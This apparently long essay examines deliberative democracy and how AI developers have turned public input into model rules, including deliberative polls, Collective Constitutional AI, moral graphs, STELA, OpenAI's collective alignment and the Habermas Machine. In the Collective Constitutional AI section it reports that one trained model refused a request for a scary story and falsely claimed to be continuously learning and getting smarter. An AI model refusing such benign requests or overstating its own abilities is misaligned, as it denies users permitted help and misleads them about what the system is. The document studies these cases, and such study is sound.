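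In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine such polls covering thirteen issues. They calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted any one line. In the example of three equal groups whose votes go in a circle, that share is two thirds, the minimum for three options without ties. They also calculated an index of agreement on first choices, which is roughly the chance that two random participants share a favourite. Four of the issues show how differently the two measures can behave.

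| Issue | Rankings that fit one line, before → after | Agreement on first choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 51.5% → 80.3% | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Electricity policy, one Texas utility (WTU) | 37.4% → 49.6% | 54.3% → 27.6% |
| Passenger flights, New Haven airport | 77.3% → 81.1% | 55.3% → 50.1% |
| Australia's head of state | 82.8% → 77.6% | 38.5% → 47.5% |

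Across all thirteen issues, the share of rankings that fitted one line rose by about 10 percentage points on average, while agreement on first choices fell by nearly 5 points. In the Texas poll, people came away with a clearer shared understanding of the options but agreed much less about which was best. The option that would have won a majority vote changed in eight of the thirteen cases, so deliberation can alter a decision even when it doesn't bring people closer to agreement.

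An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions caused much of the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, rankings on tax revenue became more orderly mainly or entirely while that half was discussing it. Learning also seems to matter, because the share of rankings that fitted one line rose by about 15 percentage points among participants who did better on a factual quiz at the end, compared with 5 among the rest. The researchers treat factual knowledge as a stand-in for learning and thought more generally, which is reasonable but indirect.

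The effect depended on how much attention an issue had already received. It averaged about 13 points on the ten issues of low or moderate prominence and was close to zero on the three prominent ones: the Australian head of state, the British monarchy and the airport. On these, rankings became more orderly among the better informed and less orderly among the less informed. It is hard to say which pattern a discussion about grave news would follow, because few people have thought about what an AI assistant should do with a scan, but many have firm views about what a son owes his dying father.

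### Who moves, and who speaks

Discussion can also change people's views in ways that have little to do with reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew attention to group polarization, in which a group ends up holding a more extreme version of the view it started with. List notes that researchers have seen this mainly in groups whose members are alike, so members of the like-minded panel that chose "Tell" might arrive thinking that assistants should usually tell patients and leave thinking that they always should.

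Deliberation works better in mixed groups with trained moderators, which deliberative polls use. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) tested whether members of small groups converge on one attitude, become more extreme, or move towards the attitudes of socially advantaged members. Across 21 deliberative polls, it found that none of these effects was strong or routine. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 registered voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

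These results address part of Fraser's worry about status, but attitude scores can miss many of its effects. If the cleaner already shares the doctor's opinion, or has never heard an alternative to it, neither score will move towards the other. The scores also don't measure how much each person spoke.

Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker measured speaking time in experiments published in 2012. They formed 94 groups of five people and varied the number of women in each from none to five. They assigned each group to choose a principle for redistributing income by either majority rule or unanimity. Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with a few women that decided unanimously, and in mostly female groups that decided by majority.

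A plausible explanation is that unanimity gives a small minority a veto, so the rest of the group has a reason to draw its members out, while majority rule lets the group ignore them. Under majority rule, women gain influence when they outnumber men. A developer who seats two family carers on a panel of ten professionals could give the carers more influence by requiring everyone to agree. This is less certain to work for differences of profession or class, since the experiments varied gender. Requiring unanimity also puts pressure on the last person holding out.

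Changing the rules of a meeting may do little about inequality outside it. Deveaux (2016), in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women in Contexts of Traditional Political Authority*, examines land reform in South Africa after apartheid, where laws of 2003 and 2004 strengthened traditional leaders' control over communal land. She reports that in many areas these leaders began to withdraw women's rights to that land. She argues that including more women in local deliberation may not be enough, because the men they would be challenging also hold authority over their daily lives. Similarly, a daughter-in-law who depends on the grandfather for her home may not contradict him, even if a moderator divides the speaking time fairly.

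### Asking the public about chatbots

Technology companies have begun to use deliberative polls to ask how AI should behave. Meta has worked on several with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Their first, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, was also the first global deliberative poll. The lab counted more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries.

The second, in October 2023, asked what principles should guide how chatbots engage with users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) reports 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Meta's account of the results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and could be human-like,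 as long as people were informed in both cases.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's full report (2024) compares participants with control groups, who answered the same questions without deliberating. This separates the effect of deliberating from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. If support for a proposal rose by 12 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, the estimated effect would be 8 points. The report also breaks results down by gender, age, education and use of chatbots, so readers can check whether overall support hides disagreement between groups.

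Later polls have covered AI agents, which act for a user instead of only answering questions. In an October 2024 poll, participants considered how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash joined Meta for a forum in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States, who considered how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

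Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The organisers again used control groups.

Such polls are good evidence of what a sample of the public thinks after hearing arguments on several sides, but weaker evidence of what the public would have put on the agenda. For example, a poll on how agents should personalise their services leaves out the question of whether people want personalised services at all. This problem isn't limited to polls run by companies. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes how Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for an American poll on democratic reform. Including both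 camps guards against partisan bias, but the poll will still omit any proposal that neither camp thinks of.

### From changed minds to shared interests

Suppose a deliberative poll on the three rules for grave news raises support for "Ask" from 50% to 75%, while support in the control group doesn't change. The organisers can conclude that deliberating increased support, but not yet that "Ask" protects an interest everyone shares. Participants may have understood the widower's and the mother's reasons, or they may have got used to the organisers' way of describing the problem. The remaining 25% may also include most of the people who would find "Ask" hardest to live with.

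Reduced polarization is no better as a test, since Apel's drug dealers also reduced their differences. Patients and relatives might move closer because each group has answered the other's objections, because the relatives gave way, or because both groups settled on a rule that leaves the night nurses to handle every phone call from someone frightened.

Niemeyer, Veri and Dryzek (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure how well a group reasons. They compare how far each pair of participants agrees about the considerations that matter with how far the pair agrees about the options. If the group is reasoning well, the two levels of agreement should roughly match, so that people who share concerns tend to favour similar rules. The match improved in most of the 19 forums they studied. This measure would help to distinguish participants who have worked out what their concerns imply from those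 who have merely followed a confident speaker. But the panel that chose "Tell" might score very well on it, since its members shared both their concerns and their conclusion.

For a more demanding test, organisers could give a second group the first group's reasons for choosing its rule and see whether the second group chooses it too. Using another random sample from the same population would mainly check whether the first result was a fluke. To check whether the rule only seemed universal because of who was in the first group, organisers would need to change the mix of people, such as by choosing a group in which most come from families that keep bad news from the patient. If that group also chose "Ask", and defended it with reasons the first group had found convincing, the case for a shared interest would be stronger.

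Organisers could vary the framing, much as the New Haven researchers varied the order of topics. Half the groups would first discuss how much patients should learn, and the other half would first discuss who should carry the burden of deciding. If the first set chose "Ask" and the second chose "Tell", the developer would know that the result depended on the opening question. If both sets agreed, that would be stronger evidence than the result of a larger sample in which every group began with the same question.

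(U) also requires attention to the people a rule burdens, whom a poll's average hides. Researchers could identify them before the discussion begins. For "Tell", they include patients who would rather not know; for "Family", patients who want to know but whose relatives would keep quiet; and for "Ask", people who think a sick person shouldn't have to choose. Members of each group could say privately whether they accept the rule, which reason persuaded them, and whether they would still accept it if no one else could find out their answer. Even a clear yes might reflect resignation. Deveaux warns that women in very unequal communities may be unable or unwilling to examine their own circumstances critically, so researchers would also have to ask what alternatives people believed they had.

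Follow-up interviews could show whether people still accept the rule after living with it. A patient who welcomed "Ask" in a conference room may feel differently when the question appears on a phone the night before an operation. For rules about terminal illness, many of the people whose answers matter most will have died before the second interview. The gap between patients and caregivers in the Indian hospital survey is a reason not to let relatives answer for them.

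## How have AI developers turned public input into rules?

A deliberative poll can show that three quarters of participants favour "Ask", but someone still has to turn what participants said into instructions for training a model, and may change the meaning in doing so. Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, have tried this. Their methods differ in whether participants could answer one another's reasons, and in how well the results separate a shared interest from an opinion that many people happen to hold.

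### Voting on a constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the sample as representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

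Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, abuse and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

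The researchers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples of usable contributions, because pilot participants had been confused without them. Seven came from the constitution Anthropic was already using. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, because only the earliest voters were more likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the final text, alone or merged with similar statements. The principle against torture, slavery and cruelty, for example, passed from Anthropic's constitution to the seeds and then into the public's version. Participants might have written these principles anyway, but the final text is not entirely their own work.

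### Support in every group

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, without using their age, income or party. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. This exercise produced two groups.

The researchers then scored each statement for "group-aware consensus". They estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with the statement, and multiplied these chances together:

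score(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B)

With more groups, the formula has more terms. A score of 1 means everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means at least one group has no supporters. To see how this differs from a majority vote, suppose group A contains 80% of participants and group B the other 20%.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Score |
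|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Second | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first two statements would tie in an ordinary vote, but the formula heavily penalises the one that group B rejects.

Only the third would have entered the public's constitution, where the cut-off was about 0.72. The researchers set it by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepting the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas. Matching the number of ideas made training more likely to work and the models easier to compare, but it is unrelated to how much support a norm needs. The cut-off also becomes stricter with more groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass with three groups and fail with four.

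Agreement was generally high, with a median score of 0.70 across all 275 statements. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines. Some of the agreement is probably due to how general many statements were, since few people would vote against an AI being respectful.

### From statements to a trained model

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles to choose between possible replies, so the researchers reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people independently merged statements that made the same point, then settled their differences by discussion. The finished constitution has 75 principles.

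Even light editing can change a norm. One merged statement required the AI to "never provide misinformation". The matching principle appears to be the one that favours the response "least intended to provide misinformation". The statement forbids all false information, but the principle is a way to choose between two replies based on intention, so the model still has to prefer one when both are false.

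The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, which included age, disability and religion. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but judged the Anthropic model slightly more harmless. The gap of 22 Elo points implies that raters would prefer the Anthropic model in about 53% of harmlessness comparisons.

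Public input didn't make the model more politically balanced. Both models reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, and the public model matched every political group's answers less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality.

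The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution. Their evidence on this comes from prompts they wrote to bring out differences between the models. The public model explained why the moon landing wasn't faked when asked whether it was, while the standard model said it had no view. The standard model wrote a very scary story about death on request, but the public model refused, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. The public model also claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter when asked whether it could learn new things. A principle about showing improvement had apparently led it to exaggerate, despite several other principles about honesty.

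The same problem would arise with grave news. The public's constitution calls for the response that is "as truthful as possible", which supports "Tell". It also calls for the least scary response, which could support "Family", and the one that "most respects human autonomy", which supports "Ask". Each principle had wide support in both opinion groups, but the constitution doesn't rank them. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model and that choosing between conflicting principles would need much more human input.

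### What agreement across groups can show

Participants in this exercise could vote against a statement or propose a different one, but they couldn't ask its author to explain it or reply to the explanation. They might still have learned something from reading other people's statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion between participants could produce "a more reflective public voice".

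Agreement across groups is still a partial sign of a shared interest, because a norm that merely expresses one group's outlook should get less support from people who don't share it. If people who vote like the mother and people who vote like the grandfather both accept a norm, it is less likely to be only one side's preference. Multiplying the groups' support also prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, which brings the method closer to (U) than a majority vote is.

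But (U) requires that each person could accept a norm, and a group score can be high even when some people couldn't. Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements together, so the people whom one rule burdens may be spread across both groups. Suppose a tenth of each group would dread learning that they were dying. "Tell" could score 0.81 and enter the constitution even if all of them voted against it. Like a ranking, the score also leaves out people's reasons.

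Drawing both groups from one country creates another blind spot, because an assumption they share will look like agreement across a divide. A seed statement that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives is missing from the public's constitution, although four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own text concerned people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Many of the people with the most reason to want such a principle lived outside the country and had no vote. Huang and colleagues warn that their participants can't speak for people elsewhere, and ask anyone using the method to state which public it represents.

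Giving every group an effective veto can also keep a shared interest out of the rules. If one group benefits from a practice that harms another, it can vote down the protection the other group needs. Such a veto could easily exclude what Habermas calls suppressed generalizable interests, because the people who benefit from an arrangement may see nothing wrong with it.

Finally, the filter removes disputes without resolving them. The opinion groups disagreed about a seed statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and about another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither became a principle. The mother and the grandfather disagree about something similar, and an assistant with no principle to apply will rely on its earlier training. Leaving a dispute out of the constitution also makes the public look more united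 than it was. The researchers published the votes, so outsiders can still find the statements that divided people.

### Asking people what lies behind a slogan

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that searching for agreement across groups favors vague statements, such as the public constitution's instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Some of their other examples are unfair. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the values the process found, but Huang and colleagues report that this statement failed for lack of support. The general criticism is still sound, because people can vote for the same vague statement while understanding it differently.

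Their alternative begins with a private interview. With support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the second from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third from somebody asking what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI should consider when answering.

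To get past slogans such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer might ask people about a difficult choice they had made themselves, or about someone they admired and what that person would have paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists what a person looks for when choosing well. Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguishes what people want to honour in a choice from what merely helps them get something else. For example, when you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value being able to talk intimately there.

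Cards can show that people who use the same word mean different things. One card related to honesty is about admitting the limits of your evidence, another is about wording things so that nobody misunderstands, and a third is about saying what feels true to yourself. Cards can also show that people disagree less than they seem to. In the abortion case, some participants wanted the chatbot to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience, but a single reply could do both.

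Participants then compared values. Each read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with something else that matters. If most participants agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

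The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values. Support passes along the arrows, so if participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements. They compare this to asking everybody to recommend the best person they know for a job and following the chain of recommendations, instead of holding a popular vote.

The researchers wanted the method to recognise relevant experience without choosing experts in advance. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, because (U) focuses particularly on the people a norm affects. However, only 22% of those 60 interviews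 produced "Informed Autonomy", and the rest produced 19 other values, so it isn't clear that the method found what people with this experience had learned as a group.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought their own value had been placed fairly, even if others had judged a different one wiser. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, and the moral graph scored higher on all their questions about legitimacy. These ratings reflect how participants felt about the process, so they don't show that its results serve everyone.

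The moral graph records more of people's reasoning than Polis does. For example, the daughter might tell the interviewer that nobody should give her mother bad news. When asked what she watches for, she might say signs that her mother still has something to look forward to. The mother of young children might say she looks for time to make plans. Participants might then decide that a third value, finding out what a patient is ready to hear, preserves what mattered in both.

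But the participants never meet, so they can't reply to one another. They react to stories written by a language model, which the researchers instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The grandfather could object that nobody saw a story in which an independent woman learns to rely on her son. Writing stories in both directions would help show whether people were responding to the values or to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that more work is needed to learn how easily a convincing story sways people.

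The paper has other limits. All the participants were American, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. They expect some conflicts over power to have no balancing value, and they left about 4% of conflicts out of the graph. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, although one of them tested the idea by talking to a version of GPT-4 that looked up suitable cards before each reply.

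*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team and others, extends the criticism to every constitution or specification written in ordinary prose. Such a text doesn't define what counts as a value or how one value supports another, so the model has to infer both. The paper recommends that developers use structures that record why people hold a value, and it cites the lists on the values cards as an early example. It acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical. A recorded reason is easier to challenge than a bare statement, but recording it doesn't show that other people could accept it.

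### Groups that talked to each other

Google DeepMind's researchers brought 44 people together in eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 for *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They held two groups each for women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans. The researchers chose these communities partly because of their history of marginalisation in the United States.

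Before each 90-minute session, participants rated several conversations between a user and a chatbot and explained their ratings. The researchers chose conversations that were neither harmless nor flagrantly offensive, using themes suggested by experts on abusive speech. During the session, a moderator asked participants to give their reasons and say what they thought in light of others' comments. Participants then privately rated each conversation again.

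Participants' comments on two chatbot conversations raised points that voting on the statement "The AI should be accurate" would not have brought out. In the first conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and pointed the user to someone who could. In the second, the chatbot attributes the small number of African Americans in technology to the digital divide. A participant called this partly correct but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

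Two researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into provisional rules, then combined those that overlapped. For example, three groups had complained in slightly different words about a chatbot making assumptions about users, and their complaints became one rule. Outside experts checked the wording against what people had said. The researchers then compared the resulting 38 rules with the developers' rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They did not train a model on the new rules.

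| Type of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

(Some rules fit several categories, and the researchers counted them in each.)

People in the focus groups emphasised impartiality much more than the developers had in their rules, as did the public in the Polis exercise. But the two groups may have meant different things by it, so the two methods may not have independently found a shared interest. Several statements in the Polis exercise were requests for the AI to present both sides of political questions. In the focus groups, people objected to a chatbot favouring one ethnic group or treating one culture as normal. A chatbot that presents both sides of a debate could still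 treat the majority's culture as normal if both sides take that culture for granted.

The focus groups were reacting to conversations about stereotypes and insults, which rarely prompt people to ask for rights such as education. The absence of human rights from their rules therefore doesn't mean that participants thought rights unimportant. The researchers' choice of examples shaped what participants discussed, as the choice of topics does in a deliberative poll.

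Of the projects described here, STELA comes closest to letting participants answer one another's reasons, but its rules don't represent agreements. The two researchers included any rule that either of them had noted, so a rule could rest on a single person's remark. This is a good way to find concerns that developers have overlooked, but it doesn't test whether everyone could accept the rules. The groups also met separately, like Fraser's counterpublics, and the four communities never discussed the combined list together.

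All four communities produced some of the same rules, including rules about factual accuracy, citing reliable sources and avoiding harmful stereotypes. Because each community reached these rules through its own discussion, the overlap is somewhat better evidence of a shared interest than matching votes would be. But all the participants spoke fluent English and lived in the United States, and the same moderation and examples of toxic speech may have led them towards similar conclusions.

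### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

Of AI developers, OpenAI has connected public input most directly to a document it uses. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision of the company's published rules. At the time, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, and it hoped to consider much broader public input in future.

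OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than reading the Model Spec. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt, gave their reasons, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

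OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI adds that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation and could make the Spec seem closer to public opinion than its wording is. The average also doesn't show who disagrees. It would be 80% if every participant disagreed with the ranker on a fifth of the prompts, or if a fifth of the participants disagreed with it on all of them. The second case would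 be much more worrying under (U).

OpenAI used the largest disagreements to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in people's rankings and reasons, drafted new wording, and kept the wording that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model judged whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

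Proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand news summary, reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking rules, which override requests from users and product developers.

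Participants in this study gave reasons, but other participants didn't respond to them. The closest thing to deliberation happened inside the company, where staff considered, for instance, whether a permissive rule might let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Participants judged each prompt in isolation and may never have thought of this. OpenAI's reviewers could have been right to reject a popular proposal on such grounds. But if participants had heard the objection, they might have changed their minds or shown that it was weaker than staff believed. The company says it didn't check its final proposals with the people whose answers inspired them.

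The study covered a wider range of countries than the American projects, so it could better expose assumptions peculiar to one society. OpenAI made limited use of this advantage because it focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It acknowledges that those disagreements can reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone". A rule about who should hear a terminal diagnosis might well be an example, and averaging the answers from Japan, Kenya and the Netherlands wouldn't help a developer write it.

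### Public input and longer documents

In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company was investing in to help people keep control over how AI behaves. The Polis exercise would be hard to repeat with Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, because that document consists mostly of explanation, which can't be replaced by voting on single sentences. The 2023 version was a list of short instructions, so a list of public statements could replace it in training.

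People could still judge what a long document leads a model to do. A developer could show the mother, the widower and the grandfather how the assistant handled the same scan for three different patients, as STELA's moderators showed participants conversations about scholarships and schools. The three could then explain what was wrong with a reply, hear why someone else thought it was right, and look for a change they could all accept. The developer would have to rewrite the document, retrain the model and bring them back to check whether the new replies were what they had meant.

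## Can a language model mediate or replace deliberation?

The mother, the widower and the grandfather might agree on a better reply in an afternoon, but no human mediator could read a thousand people's views of the same scan and draft something they might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained to mediate. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, called the system the "Habermas Machine" after Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

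### From five opinions to one statement

The machine is a "caucus mediator", which deals with each person privately and then proposes something the whole group might accept. For a group of five, one round goes like this:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Most give a position and a reason, in about 65 words.
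2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate "group statements".
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners to show the group.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
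6. Each participant writes a private critique of the selected statement. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques too. The participants rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the earlier winner.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. The second model is a reward model that the researchers fitted with the same Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it takes a person's written opinion as input, so the same statement can score high for the mother and low for the grandfather. The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements head to head. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories between statements, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

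Suppose the machine has three candidate statements about grave news: "Results" (giving patients their results in full), "Wishes" (finding out beforehand what a patient wants to know), and "Relatives" (letting the family decide how a patient hears). The model predicts that the mother and the oncologist will rank them Results, Wishes, Relatives; the widower will rank them Wishes, Relatives, Results; and the daughter and the grandfather will rank them Relatives, Wishes, Results. In the simulated vote, "Wishes" then beats each of the others by three votes to two.

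Suppose the widower had written "I'd rather my children dealt with all that", and the model had wrongly inferred that he supported "Relatives". That statement would then win both its contests by three to two, so one misreading would change the result even though the widower never cast a vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies this as a difference between the Habermas Machine, which infers people's scores for statements, and systems that ask people for their scores directly. The widower can object in his critique to the statement he is shown, but he won't know which candidates the machine discarded.

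### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, who discussed public questions such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no critique stage.

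A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, the qualities that matter most under (U).

The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original about two thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only one version of the machine received them. Groups ranked the statements from that version higher.

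Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39% in the first of the main experiments. Participants reported that their own views moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and did not move in 60%.

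To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to cause this convergence, the researchers had 372 people rate one another's written opinions without a mediator. These groups did not become more united. The paper's summary describes this as discussants directly exchanging views, but they couldn't question or answer one another. The experiment therefore shows that the machine's effect goes beyond sharing opinions, but not whether it works better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

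The treatment of minorities is harder to interpret. The researchers placed every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, participants' own positions tended to shift towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20 to 26%.

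People in the minority may have joined the majority because it had accepted their point, or they may have given up the argument after getting friendlier wording. A weight of 0.36 measures where a statement falls between yes and no, so it can't show whether anyone answered the grandfather's reason.

Finally, the team held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony such assemblies usually hear. On five questions, opinion moved in the same direction across the groups.

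| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues take the shifts as a sign that deliberation helped shared perspectives emerge. But every group used the same machine, so a bias in its writing could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no reliable link. This check wouldn't catch a framing common to all the statements, such as always discussing prison in terms of rehabilitation and never what victims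 are owed.

### Does the machine deserve its name?

Some of Habermas's conditions are easier to meet through the machine than in person. Nobody can interrupt, everyone gets the same space to write, and a cleaner can criticise a statement without having to contradict a doctor face to face. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The participants also never addressed one another. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández notes that each participant writes twice and evaluates twice, always alone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the critique rounds with pushing people past their first reactions, but still calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation. At the invented meeting, the grandfather asked the mother where her right to the truth came from, and her answer about choosing a guardian changed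 what he could accept. Through the machine, he could put that question in his critique, but the reply would be a redrafted statement, and the mother might never learn that he had asked.

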